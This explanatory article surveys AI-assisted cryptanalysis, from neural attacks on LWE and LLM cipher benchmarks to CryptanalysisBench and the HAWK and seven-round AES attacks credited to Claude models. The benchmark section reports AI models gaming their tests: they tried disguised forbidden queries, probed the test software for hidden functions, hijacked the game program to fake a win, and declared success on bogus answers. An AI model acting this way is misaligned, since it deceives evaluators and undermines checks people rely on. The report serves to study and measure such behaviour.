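A second line of work went after the lattice problem behind ML-KEM, in which the attacker tries to recover the secret list s. Each sample consists of one row of the public table, a, and its published result, b, which includes a small error and wraps round at a fixed number. In *SALSA* (2022), Emily Wenger and colleagues attack this problem in three steps:

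1. *Train a transformer*, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict b from a.
2. *Read the secret out of the trained network.* Suppose numbers wrap round at 251 and the secret contains only zeros and ones. If the attacker feeds in a list with 100 in third place and zeros everywhere else, the correct answer is about 100 if the third entry of the secret is 1, and about 0 if it is 0. Repeating this for each position gives a guess at the whole secret.
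3. *Check the guess.* The attacker subtracts what the guessed secret predicts from each real b. If the guess is right, only the small errors remain. If not, training continues.

The wrapping explains why this worked only for unusual secrets. If the secret has three ones and is otherwise zero, b is the sum of three random numbers, which can wrap round at most twice, and a network can learn that. A secret for the smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 entries, about 350 of them nonzero. The sum then typically wraps round eight times or more, and the attacker sees only the final value.

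The original attack worked on secrets with up to 128 dimensions and at most four ones. There are only about 11 million such secrets, so a laptop could have tried them all in seconds. The attack's value was in showing that the approach could work at all.

Its successors did much better. *NoMod* (2025), a later attack on the same kind of problem, describes how the first successor, PICANTE, used lattice-based preprocessing. This combines samples so that the numbers in *a* shrink and the totals wrap round less often, but it also makes the errors larger. PICANTE reached 350 dimensions with up to 60 ones in the secret. VERDE, also from 2023, reached 512 dimensions and could handle secrets with small negative entries, and FRESCA reached 1,024 dimensions in 2024. By then the attacks had some practical relevance, because designers of homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting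 it, have proposed sparse secrets of about that size to save time. But conventional lattice attacks also rely mainly on this preprocessing, so the neural network did only the final part of the attack.

In 2024 Wenger and another group of colleagues compared these attacks with conventional ones. They used the parameters of Kyber, the design behind ML-KEM, but made the secrets artificially sparse. An improved SALSA and Cool and Cruel, a statistical attack that uses no neural network, recovered secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero entries in 28 to 36 hours. The standard lattice attack recovered none in more than 1,100 hours. Machine learning therefore beat the standard attack on these sparse secrets, but so did ordinary statistics once researchers had noticed the same weakness.

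NoMod replaces the transformer with a linear model. It treats samples that wrap around the modulus as corrupted data, which the model largely ignores. On Kyber-sized problems, it still recovered only sparse secrets. As of early December 2026, nobody has published an attack from this family that recovers a normal ML-KEM secret.

### Language models on classical ciphers

Gohr and Wenger chose the attack themselves and used a neural network for one part of it. A language model might also be able to devise the attack, but the evidence for that was weak in 2025. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) encrypted or encoded 501 texts in nine ways and asked seven models to recover them.

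The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, exactly recovered 98% of the texts encrypted by shifting each letter three places along the alphabet, and 96% of those in Morse code. It recovered only 1% of the texts encrypted with the Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter by an amount that depends on a keyword and which people learned to break in the nineteenth century. Giving the model one solved example of each cipher raised this to 3%. No model recovered any of the AES texts.

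The models did no better on an RSA key that was very easy to break, and none got more than 1% right. The key's modulus was only 3,233, so small that each character had to be encrypted separately. Anyone with the public key could encrypt the alphabet once and use the results to look up each character of the message.

Some of the errors suggest that the models were completing familiar English as much as decrypting. One model turned "patients with hypertension" into "patience with your expectations", and exact matches fell when the text was Shakespeare. The test conditions also made the task harder. The models could not run programs and had to answer in at most 1,536 tokens, the short chunks of text that language models process, and an average RSA ciphertext took up 1,309 tokens by itself. A human cryptanalyst would also struggle to break a Vigenère cipher without writing out any intermediate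 steps.

### How CryptanalysisBench works

Fluri and colleagues published CryptanalysisBench in July 2026 and gave the models they tested access to a computer. The benchmark contains 191 tasks, most of them based on losing entries in four competitions that NIST held to choose ciphers, hash functions, lightweight encryption and post-quantum schemes. Cryptographers seriously proposed these schemes for use, so any weaknesses in the designs are ones the designers overlooked.

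The first tier has 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The second has 142 schemes. The benchmark's designers found no practical attack on these, except for four whose known attacks were too slow for the first tier. The benchmark tests models on most of the second-tier schemes at full strength and in three weakened variants, designed to take about 2^30 to 2^40, 2^40 to 2^60 and 2^60 to 2^80 operations to break. The second tier includes a challenge set of seven ciphers, each reduced to the largest number of rounds that anyone has attacked on paper, such as seven for AES.

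In each task the model gets the scheme's source code, eight processor cores and two hours. It can practise against the program that holds the secrets. If there are several security games, it chooses which one to attack.

The attack script it submits has up to two more hours and must win against fresh secrets without further help. In tasks where the attacker only has to identify which of two messages was encrypted, the script plays 20 games and must win at least 17. Guessing would achieve that about once in 770 attempts. Each model tries every task twice, and one success is enough.

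| Model | Tier 1 schemes broken, of 49 | Tier 2 schemes broken in at least one version, of 142 | Tier 2 success rate at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 8.9% |

The rates in the last column correspond to 6 to 12 schemes. Three of the benchmark's eight authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team got access to Mythos 5 through them, so outsiders can't easily repeat those runs. The team also wanted to test GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, but those models' safeguards blocked the work.

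The gap between these results and those of Maskey and colleagues has at least two causes, newer models and the ability to write and run code. Tests of older Claude models on the first tier show that tools alone weren't enough. With the same tools, Haiku 4.5 broke nothing and often declared success after submitting an answer such as an all-zero key. Sonnet 4.5 broke nine schemes and Sonnet 4.6 broke 34.

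### What counted as a break

About 78% of each model's first-tier successes exploited the scheme's design. The rest exploited bugs in the code its designers submitted.

All five models broke the same 24 schemes, many of which had simple flaws. For example, several lightweight schemes encrypt a message and compute a tag meant to reveal tampering with the message or its header. Some of them process the header and message with the same routine and don't mark where one ends and the other begins. The header "TO BOB" with the message "PAY 5" could then get the same tag as the header "TO" with the message "BOB PAY 5", so an attacker could swap one for the other.

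In the second tier, the five models together broke 14 schemes at full strength. Ten of the breaks exploited coding errors. In EMBLEM, for instance, a faulty routine fills the public table with zeros, and in Twister a pointer error makes the code skip part of the message. Two more schemes, LIMA and DAGS, had specifications that left out a security requirement, so even an implementation that followed them correctly could be insecure. Only SpoC and KINDI had flaws in the design itself.

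Most of the real cryptanalysis in the second tier was on weakened variants. Mythos 5 broke 38 of the easiest variants by attacking the scheme, but only about eight of the hardest. The other models each broke roughly one of the hardest.

Some variants were weak by accident. For schemes without an established way to reduce them, the team asked Claude Opus 4.8 to propose smaller parameters, which sometimes introduced a new flaw. The shortened Twister, a hash function, never read the last part of a message, so any two messages that differed only there had the same hash. Each model had eight or nine wins of this kind, mostly on the easiest variants. The team classified these wins separately, but the totals in the table include them.

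### The attack on SpoC

SpoC encrypts a message and attaches a tag. It loads the key and a nonce (a number meant for a single message) into an internal state, then repeatedly scrambles the state with a fixed public function. Anyone can run the function backwards, so the key is safe only if nobody sees the whole state.

The attack needs two queries, one to encrypt an empty message and one for a message one block long. If both the message and its header are empty, the 128-bit version of SpoC skips a scrambling step it otherwise performs at the start. Together, the two replies reveal the cipher's entire state just one scrambling step after the key was loaded. The attacker reverses that step to recover the key.

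Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this attack independently, with the same two queries. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of it. Previously published attacks either worked only on shortened versions of the scrambling function or needed large amounts of data against the 64-bit version. The new attack requires control over the nonces, which an outsider wouldn't have if the system generates its own. After SpoC lost the competition, few people had much reason to keep studying it.

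### The error in KINDI's proof

KINDI is a lattice scheme for agreeing on keys. It is vulnerable to an attacker who can submit altered ciphertexts and observe how the receiver reacts. Decryption in a lattice scheme removes small errors, so a slightly altered ciphertext may still decrypt to the same result. Whether it does depends on the secret key, so every reaction reveals a little about that key.

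The usual defence, which ML-KEM uses, is a method that Eiichiro Fujisaki and Tatsuaki Okamoto published in 1999. After decrypting, the receiver encrypts the result again and rejects the ciphertext if it differs from the new one. The receiver therefore rejects any altered ciphertext, and the attacker learns nothing.

KINDI's designers left the check out to save time. They justified this with a lemma that only one ciphertext could lead to any given shared key. Mythos 5 found that the lemma is false, because small changes to a ciphertext can leave the shared key unchanged. It wrote an attack that makes such changes, observes which ones alter the shared key, and uses the results to work out the private key.

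KINDI's published security proof was wrong, which is a more worrying kind of failure than a reduction that loses too many bits. The attack doesn't solve the underlying lattice problem, though, and it wouldn't work on a scheme that re-encrypts.

### Remembering an attack or finding it

Every scheme in the first tier has a published attack, which the models may have seen in training. Opus 4.8 clearly recalled some of these attacks. For example, it recognised RLCE-KEM, named the three researchers who had broken it, and rebuilt their attack in about 100 minutes. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 rarely named earlier work and more often derived an attack from the code or gave the problem to an automatic equation solver.

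Fluri and colleagues read the models' working to separate these cases, but it is hard to interpret because the researchers had told each model not to recall known solutions and to work from first principles. On one scheme, Mythos 5 wrote that "known attacks exist" but that it had to work from first principles. A model that remembered an attack and presented it as a derivation would look much like one that discovered it.

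In a separate experiment, the team gave three models a document describing the published attack. Opus 4.8 rose from 36 successes to 45, Sonnet 5 from 37 to 40, and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44. The models never opened the document in close to half the tasks they solved. The modest gains for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, which had scored higher than Opus 4.8 without the document, suggest that not knowing the attack wasn't their main difficulty.

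AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, offers a cleaner test because researchers published an efficient attack on its central component in May 2026, after the training cutoffs of all the models tested. The attacker sees the results of combining a fixed secret with a series of public numbers and tries to recover the secret. This is harder with fewer numbers, and the published attack works with 11 in about 33 hours.

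No model rediscovered that attack. Two models succeeded when they could request unlimited numbers, and two others succeeded with 150 and with 25, but none succeeded with 15. The successful models all used simpler algebra, though two added a trick, not in the published paper, that lets the simpler method work with about 24 numbers.

These results are also noisy. Mythos 5 won with 25 numbers but lost with an unlimited supply, even though it could have ignored all but 25 of them. So differences of one or two schemes between models in the main table probably mean little.

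### How the models failed

On most of the first-tier schemes they didn't break, the models found the right weakness but didn't produce a working program in time. Some tried a harder attack than they needed, such as recovering a key when a forgery would have been enough. Others gave the whole problem to a general-purpose solver that never finished. On a shortened version of the cipher Simon, Opus 4.8 repeatedly identified the appropriate attack but went back to the solver each time.

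With 16 hours per task instead of two, Mythos 5 raised its first-tier score from 42 to 47. It broke SIKE, which no model had broken in two hours, after 8.9 hours using the attack published in 2022. In the second tier, the number of schemes broken in at least one version rose from 61 to 75. Of the 57 second-tier tasks that went from failure to success, Mythos 5 had already identified the weakness in about 49 during the shorter run. The extra successes at full strength were again mostly coding errors. The added time mainly improved the model's engineering, which is reassuring about the risk of sudden insights but less so about attacks already in the literature.

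When tested on full-strength schemes, the models often concluded that a scheme was secure and then looked for ways to cheat. They tried odd spellings of forbidden queries and searched the test software for unlisted functions. GPT-5.5 did this most, running hundreds of automated sessions at a time. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the program that runs the game and made it report a win, which the checker accepted. Opus 4.8 more often tested a real attack and then reported that it had not broken the scheme.

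The instructions may have encouraged this behaviour by stating that every scheme could be broken efficiently, which nobody knows to be true of most second-tier schemes. An automatically checked test is only as reliable as its checker, so the team also needed to read the models' working.

### Which schemes and attacks the benchmark leaves out

CryptanalysisBench has to run every attack, so it excludes most of what cryptanalysts publish about strong ciphers. It would have counted the improved July 2026 attack on seven-round AES as a failure. Fluri and colleagues suggest that models could instead submit formal proofs for a computer to check, but they haven't built this.

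Schneier (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* that Anthropic had used the benchmark to find the new attacks on HAWK and on a shortened version of AES. But HAWK is not among the benchmark's 191 tasks, and Anthropic says its researchers found those attacks in separate projects and helped build the benchmark so that others could continue the work.

The benchmark also omits most of the schemes that people depend on. It excludes the competition winners except AES, so ML-KEM and ML-DSA don't appear. RSA-2048 is also missing. The two entries called Post-Quantum RSA are unusual designs that use enormous keys to try to resist quantum attacks. Elliptic curves appear only in SIKE, which uses them very differently from X25519, and in a hash function called ECOH. No task requires a model to compute an ordinary elliptic-curve discrete logarithm.

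The most relevant results for ML-KEM are those for NewHope, Saber and FrodoKEM, which rely on similar lattice problems. No model broke the full-strength version of any of these schemes in the two-hour runs, but this is weak evidence of security. Two hours is very little time for a research problem, and the team spent far less effort on each scheme than a determined attacker would. A failure could mean that the scheme is secure, that the model wasn't good enough, or that the model ran out of time.

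The published scores also cover only models available by July 2026. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, has published a post on practical cryptanalysis with an internal model. In August, Naskrecki (2026) reported results in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* from a different setup, in which AI agents propose, test and refine attacks on their own. The agents must produce a concrete example of each failure and the code to reproduce it, and a human researcher then decides whether the evidence amounts to a break.

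Eight published constructions failed in this way. One was a commitment scheme, which is meant to fix a message in advance while keeping it hidden, but its commitments could be opened to show any message. Another was a hash function used for signatures. It gave the same result for two readable messages of equal length, so a signature on one would also be valid for the other. Three other targets yielded no attack. As with SpoC and KINDI, the faults were in how designers had used their building blocks, and Naskrecki places each fault "one level above" the underlying hardness assumption.

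## AI-found attacks on the HAWK signature scheme and shortened AES

Unlike SpoC and KINDI, HAWK fell to an attack on its underlying hard problem. Anthropic announced the attack on 28 July 2026, together with a faster attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128, and credited the main ideas in both to its model Claude Mythos Preview. The same model had earlier found fixable bugs in cryptographic libraries, but these two attacks work even if the code has no bugs.

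HAWK dates from 2022. In May 2026 it was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine that advanced to the third round of NIST's competition for signature schemes (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). Its attractions were speed, 555-byte signatures and whole-number arithmetic. But the hard problem its security relies on was fairly new, and in its report on the second round NIST asked cryptographers to study it further.

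### HAWK's hidden grid

A HAWK key hides an ordinary square grid. In a two-dimensional version, the secret key might be a pair of arrows, (2, 1) and (1, 1). You can reach every point with whole-number coordinates by adding and subtracting copies of them. The public key gives only the arrows' squared lengths, 5 and 2, and a third number, 3, that fixes the angle between them. Rotating the arrows and the grid together wouldn't change these numbers, so they don't directly reveal which way the grid is turned.

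An attacker wants to find the grid's axes, which are the length-1 combinations of the two arrows. Adding x copies of the first arrow to y copies of the second gives a squared length of 5x² + 6xy + 2y². This equals 1 when x = 1 and y = −1, and when x = 1 and y = −2, which gives the two axes. The attacker can use them to construct a private key that works as well as the original. Signing a message requires finding a grid point near a target computed from that message, and anyone who knows the axes can do this by rounding coordinates.

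The lattice isomorphism problem is to find the rotation that turns one lattice into another. Trial and error solves it in two dimensions, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions proposed for use, works in 1,024 dimensions.

### A symmetry that halves the problem

An automorphism of the grid is a symmetry that moves every grid point onto a grid point without changing any distances. For example, the reflection that sends (x, y) to (x, −y) is an automorphism of the square grid. The attacker knows that the hidden grid has this symmetry but has to express it in terms of the public key.

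In the small example, the reflection turns x copies of the first arrow and y of the second into 3x + 2y copies of the first and −4x − 3y of the second. An attacker who somehow learned those four coefficients could work out which points the reflection leaves in place. They are the ones with y = −x, so he would have to search only one dimension instead of two. The shortest nonzero one is the first arrow minus the second, which is one of the axes.

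In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that something similar would work against the real scheme. A few automorphisms are already known from HAWK's algebra, but these "trivial" ones don't help. Any other would reduce key recovery to a problem of at most half the dimension and halve the number of security bits. Nobody knew how to find one from a public key, so HAWK seemed unaffected.

Mythos Preview found a way. HAWK-512's 1,024 coordinates are the coefficients of two polynomials, and flipping the sign of every second coefficient is a symmetry of the hidden grid, much like the reflection above. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe how the attack recovers it:

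1. *Write down equations for the symmetry.* The unknown coefficients that express it satisfy linear equations, which anyone can compute from the public key and its sign-flipped copy. The whole-number solutions form a new lattice with only 512 dimensions.
2. *Find that lattice's shortest vectors.* There are 514 of them. A test for odd and even entries leaves two, which are the wanted symmetry and its negative.
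3. *Recover the key.* The points that the symmetry leaves in place form a square grid with 512 dimensions, and its axes give a working private key.

Steps 2 and 3 rely on a method that Léo Ducas published in 2023. It finds the axes of a disguised square grid by repeatedly solving shortest-vector problems in about half as many dimensions, here 257. Earlier attacks on this family of problems had all used complex conjugation, a different symmetry of the polynomials. With that symmetry, the same construction gives a lattice with 768 dimensions instead of 512.

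### Did the attack halve HAWK's key size?

The time to find a shortest vector grows exponentially with the dimension. One common estimate is 2^(0.292d) operations for dimension d, so halving d halves the exponent. Anthropic describes the result as a faster enumeration attack, which would mean searching systematically through possible short vectors. The program it released instead uses a sieve, which builds a huge list of vectors and combines pairs to get shorter ones. A smaller dimension makes both methods faster.

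The table measures computation in logic gates, the unit HAWK's designers used. NIST estimates that finding an AES-128 key by exhaustive search takes about 2^143 gates, so a scheme claimed to take 2^150 gates to break offers roughly 128 bits of security.

| Version | Dimension to search, before | After | Cost before | Cost after, proven | Cost after, heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2^150 | at most 2^108 | about 2^81 |
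| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2^288 | at most 2^182 | about 2^147 |

The proven figures put HAWK-512 at 108 bits, down from 150, which is a drop of less than half. They are cautious because they allow for about 2^22 shortest-vector searches, while the designers' estimate of 2^150 assumed only 2^9. The figures in the heuristic column are based on assumptions similar to the designers', and those exponents fall by nearly half. HAWK-1024 ends up about as strong as HAWK-512 was supposed to be, which is what Anthropic means when it says that restoring the lost security would require keys twice as large.

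If the heuristic estimate for HAWK-512 is right, the hypothetical machine described earlier, which does 10^18 operations a second, would need about four weeks to carry out the attack. That figure ignores the time spent moving data in and out of memory, which is considerable for a sieve. Straznickas and Weis didn't try to break HAWK-512.

The attack recovered private keys for two HAWK-256 public keys. Each recovery took a few hours on one 96-core server, every attempt succeeded, and the recovered keys passed the signing test in HAWK's own reference software. Anthropic's announcement lists the work for this attack as falling from 2^64 to 2^38. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) points out that the paper's figures are 2^62 and 2^38, and that these are for a single shortest-vector search under the simple estimate. Under the gate count used in the table, one search falls from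 2^74 to 2^52. A 96-core server executes more than 2^50 instructions in a few hours, so 2^38 can't be a literal count of the work.

The attack doesn't apply to ML-DSA or to Falcon, a lattice signature scheme that NIST is standardising. It depends on HAWK's choice of polynomials. Straznickas and Weis identify other families of polynomials that lack the extra symmetry, so a redesigned HAWK might have avoided this particular attack.

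### HAWK's withdrawal, and the other attacks of that summer

HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition on 29 July, the day after the announcement. Several accounts report this, including *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) and a timeline by the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). Encryption Consulting, a security vendor, adds that NIST has marked the scheme as withdrawn.

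Anthropic had sent the attack to the designers in June, so the decision was less sudden than it looked. Qtonic Quantum (2026), another vendor, summarised the discussion on NIST's mailing list. The designers concluded that either larger parameters or a more complicated type of lattice would make HAWK uncompetitive, so the attack ended the scheme even though nobody could run it against the proposed sizes. One participant had observed that a HAWK-1024 public key and signature together were already about as large as those of ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of an existing standard.

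In June, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described a separate attack that would run in polynomial time if four plausible assumptions held. That would have been far worse for HAWK than Anthropic's result. Saarinen spent two days implementing the attack with the help of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at a toy size of 8, but in none of 51 trials at size 16. He traced the problem to the fourth assumption, and Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues agreed that the attack appears to need more than polynomial time.

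Hengyi Luo then told the mailing list that GPT-5.6 had produced a separate attack on HAWK with little human guidance. A draft describing the attack was dated 17 July, before Anthropic's announcement. The attack reduces the problem to dimension 3n/4 + 1, which is 385 for HAWK-512, so it is weaker than Anthropic's. The draft was anonymous, so the evidence that GPT-5.6 found the attack is Luo's statement. The HAWK team was still checking the mathematics at the end of July.

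*Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), submitted on 30 July, reached the same dimension by another route. It builds on earlier work on HAWK that Pellet-Mary co-authored. So specialists were already reducing HAWK's dimension that summer and might well have reached 257 eventually, but Mythos Preview got there first, with a better result than either of these.

### How to attack seven rounds of AES

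The AES result improves a meet-in-the-middle attack. Suppose a cipher encrypts a message twice, with a different 20-bit key each time. Trying every pair of keys takes up to 2^40 attempts. But an attacker who has one message and its ciphertext can encrypt the message under all 2^20 possible first keys, store the results in a table, then decrypt the ciphertext under each possible second key and look for a match. This takes about 2^21 operations and requires storing about a million entries.

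AES has no such weak point, so attacks on it are more elaborate. Mythos Preview improved an attack from *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (Derbez, Fouque and Jean, 2013). The attacker collects an enormous number of chosen messages with their encryptions and looks for groups of messages that differ in only one byte when they reach the middle rounds. A few rounds later, such a group produces a sequence of byte values with far fewer possibilities than a random sequence would have. The attacker lists these possibilities in a table beforehand. He then guesses nine bytes of key material from the outer rounds, uses them to undo those rounds, and checks whether the resulting sequence is in the table.

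Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* presents Mythos Preview's way to avoid guessing one of those nine bytes. The S-box is the step in AES that replaces each byte with another. It takes the byte's reciprocal in a number system with 256 elements, then applies a simpler scrambling. The attacker needs a property of the sequence that stays the same whatever the unknown key byte is.

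An example with ordinary numbers shows that such properties exist. For 0, 1, 2 and 3, the gap between the first and third numbers times the gap between the second and fourth is 4. The gap between the first and fourth times the gap between the second and third is 3, so the ratio of the two products is 4/3. Adding 1 to each number and taking reciprocals gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the same calculation again gives 4/3. Adding 5 instead of 1 would also give 4/3, so someone who doesn't know what was added can still recognise the sequence.

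Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint with this kind of invariance for the AES sequences, and called it a Möbius Bridge after the mathematical name for such transformations. The attacker stores fingerprints in the table instead of raw sequences, and so no longer has to guess one key byte. Since a key byte has 256 possible values, the attack needs 256 times fewer guesses.

### Why the gain is smaller than it sounds

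Computing the fingerprint in the obvious way takes about 2^19 table lookups per entry, which is more work than skipping the guess saves. Mythos Preview found shortcuts that reduced this to about 390 (2^8.6). With these shortcuts, the attack's running time falls from 2^99 to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how it is measured. Anthropic's claim that the attack is 200 to 800 times faster comes from this range.

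On the same imaginary machine, the calculation would take between 24 and about 100 years, down from 20,000. But the attacker also needs 2^105 chosen messages encrypted under a single key. Encrypting them would take the victim's computer over a million years, even if it were as fast as that machine and did nothing else. The new attack needs as many messages as the old one, so it doesn't shorten this step.

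Published figures for seven-round attacks can look contradictory. Fluri and colleagues' list, cited earlier, has an attack with 2^97 messages and 2^99 operations, while Anthropic started from one with 2^105 messages and 2^99 operations. Both are versions of the 2013 attack. The first needs fewer messages but stores a bigger table, with about 2^98 entries against 2^90. Some lists give the second version's time as 2^105 because they include the victim's work in encrypting the messages. If an attack is rated by the largest of its time, data and memory requirements, the 200-fold speedup is no improvement, because the attack still needs 2^105 messages.

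*AI Broke a NIST Candidate* reports that Nasr and Carlini acknowledge this and offer a second version that balances the resource requirements better. Its largest requirement is 2^96.3, compared with 2^99 for the best version from 2013. That improvement of about 6.5 times is the fairer figure to quote. Matthew Green, in Cryptography Engineering, doubts even the speedup in running time, because nobody can run the attack and an analysis on paper may prove wrong once all the details are worked out. None of these results affects the full ten rounds of AES.

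### What the model did and what people did

The researcher who directed the HAWK work had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices. Several copies of Mythos Preview worked together with access to published papers and mathematical software. They began with a long literature review. One copy examined the key idea and rejected it as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work, and the two agreed after exchanging messages. The researcher mostly managed the project, for example by advising the model on how to keep track of ideas. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours.

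Mythos Preview wouldn't engage with the AES problem at first, and early runs ended with messages such as "AES-128 r5/r6 is just genuinely hard". This was a reasonable view of a cipher that experts have studied for over two decades. The researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its agents' instructions to have them look for new ideas. After it made some progress on six rounds, the researcher asked why it wasn't attempting seven.

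Over the next three days the researcher sent three substantive prompts, none of which contained any cryptography. They told the model to stop looking for simple attacks, stay with the same cipher, and aim for something worth publishing. At the end of those three days one run produced the Möbius Bridge, and a few more days of work turned it into the published attack. By then the model had written about a billion tokens.

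Anthropic says the model worked "almost entirely autonomously" on AES, which seems a fair description of the mathematics. But people chose the target, built the software that kept the agents running and pressed the model to do better. If the researcher had accepted its first answer, there would have been no result. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) notes that the model didn't decide by itself to study AES or to publish anything.

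Each attack cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges for its models. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* concludes that a publishable result in cryptanalysis now costs about that much and takes a week. That estimate leaves out most of the human labour, at least for AES.

### Why checking took longer than finding

Two researchers spent several hundred hours over nearly a month convincing themselves that the AES attack was correct. They weren't cryptographers and had to learn much of the subject first, so specialists might have been quicker. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because anyone could run the program and check whether the key it produced signed messages. Daniel Apon, a cryptographer on NIST's mailing list, reported within about five hours that the result was correct.

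Green argues that verification is now the bottleneck. In his experience, models produce real results, but they are better at producing false ones that look real. Machine-checkable proofs would help, but an expert still has to confirm that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means. Saarinen asked on the mailing list that AI-assisted attacks come with either a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a smaller target. Apon wanted agreed rules for judging such claims because he feared there would soon be too many for people to review.

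AI can also make checking faster, as Saarinen showed when he checked the June attack on HAWK in two days. But he could refute that attack by running it at small sizes, where it failed. No one can run the AES attack in full, so its reviewers have to follow the whole argument.

Straznickas and Weis say AI-assisted work makes attribution harder, and they thank the HAWK team for helping them credit earlier researchers for parts of the attack. A model trained on the literature may reuse an idea without indicating where it came from.

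### Was the HAWK attack new mathematics?

Green finds the HAWK attack worrying because it required no fundamentally new mathematics. In his view, it extended well-known tools and applied them more thoroughly than anyone had before, which he thinks AI systems are especially good at. Saarinen likewise says that the HAWK team already knew most of the components of the attack. Van Gent and Pulles had shown what an attacker should look for, Ducas had supplied the search method, and NIST had asked people to examine the structure that turned out to be weak.

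The attack on HAWK, like the one on SIKE, mostly combined published results, but it also needed some new work. The argument that Ducas used to prove his method makes progress fails on the new lattice, so the paper adapts a different one. The attack also depended on the idea of replacing complex conjugation with the sign flip. If many schemes have weaknesses of this type, a system that can read everything and try combinations for days will find some of them, even if it is no more insightful than the specialists.

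Cong Ling, who helped devise the June attack, was more dramatic, writing to NIST's mailing list that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis." He imagined a worst case in which AI breaks every cryptosystem people have designed. He had more reason than most to feel overtaken, since another researcher had used AI to find the error in his attack a few weeks earlier. But HAWK is only one scheme, four years old and not yet in use, so its case is weak evidence for a general claim about humans and AI.

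### LEA, Serpent and the missing failures

Anthropic also reported attacks on shortened versions of two other ciphers. LEA, an international standard for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Mythos Preview's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and finishes within an hour on a desktop computer. Mythos Preview also found a practical attack on six of Serpent's 32 rounds. Earlier attacks needed more than 2^70 pairs of messages and 2^90 decryptions. It improved attacks on three other designs, including the hash function SHA-1, by less than a factor of ten.

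The LEA attack is arguably a bigger advance than the one on AES, because it turned an infeasible calculation into a short one that anybody could check by running it. It still falls eleven rounds short of the full cipher, and Anthropic said that some keys were harder to recover than others and that it didn't yet know why. Anthropic promised full details later, but no paper on either cipher appears to have followed.

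All these reports describe successes. Anthropic says that it broadened its search after the first two attacks, but it doesn't say how many schemes it tried, how many runs found nothing, or how many apparent attacks turned out to be wrong. The $100,000 figure is therefore the cost of a successful attempt, not counting failures. If one attempt in ten works and failures cost as much, each success costs a million dollars on average. CryptanalysisBench counts failures, but its two-hour tasks are much smaller than these projects.

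HAWK was also a promising target, because a published theorem described what an attacker needed and there was an official request to look for it. Success against HAWK is therefore weak evidence of how likely an attack is to succeed on a scheme with no such lead. And Anthropic sells the model, so it has a commercial reason to publicise what worked.

Results from outside the company make it less likely that these were isolated luck. Luo's attack is one such result. In another, Saarinen used AI experiments to extend a recent attack on McEliece, an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes. The hardest key-recovery challenge anyone solved in a public contest that ended in 2024 was labelled 83 bits. Saarinen solved one labelled 252 bits in about six minutes on a laptop. However, the labels are based on a crude exhaustive search, and his method works only for certain unusual parameters,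 not for the standardised version, Classic McEliece. Neither Luo nor Saarinen published a count of failed attempts, so nobody can yet estimate how often such projects succeed.

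## The 2026 quantum algorithm against structured lattices

HAWK was still a candidate when it was broken, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA are finished standards, and ML-KEM already protects a large share of web traffic. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on the lattice problems behind both, and credited the results to unreleased Claude models. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm that would be faster than every earlier attack on certain structured lattices if they were big enough, but far slower at the sizes in use. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it had tested whether the method could become a practical threat to widely used schemes, and that "it could not."

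### Learning with errors on a small scale

Cryptographers call the problem of recovering a secret from slightly wrong equations learning with errors, or LWE. Suppose the secret is the pair of numbers 3 and 5, and all arithmetic wraps round at 17. The attacker sees three equations, each of which may be off by one:

- 4 × first + 7 × second ≈ 14
- 10 × first + 2 × second ≈ 5
- 6 × first + 9 × second ≈ 12

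The exact totals are 13, 6 and 12, so the errors are 1, −1 and 0. An attacker who ignores the errors and solves the first two equations with ordinary algebra gets 13 and 14, which are far from the secret. Putting those numbers into the third equation gives 0 instead of 12, so the attacker can tell that something is wrong, but not which equation is off or by how much.

This hardly matters with two unknowns, because there are only 289 possible secrets to try. The smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns, which makes trying every secret hopeless, so attackers search for the nearest lattice point instead.

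### What the added structure saves

In plain LWE, every multiplier is random, so 512 equations in 512 unknowns need a table of 262,144 random numbers. In Ring-LWE, only the first row of the table is random. Each later row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign flipped. If the first row is (5, 2, 9, 1), the rest are (−1, 5, 2, 9), (−9, −1, 5, 2) and (−2, −9, −1, 5).

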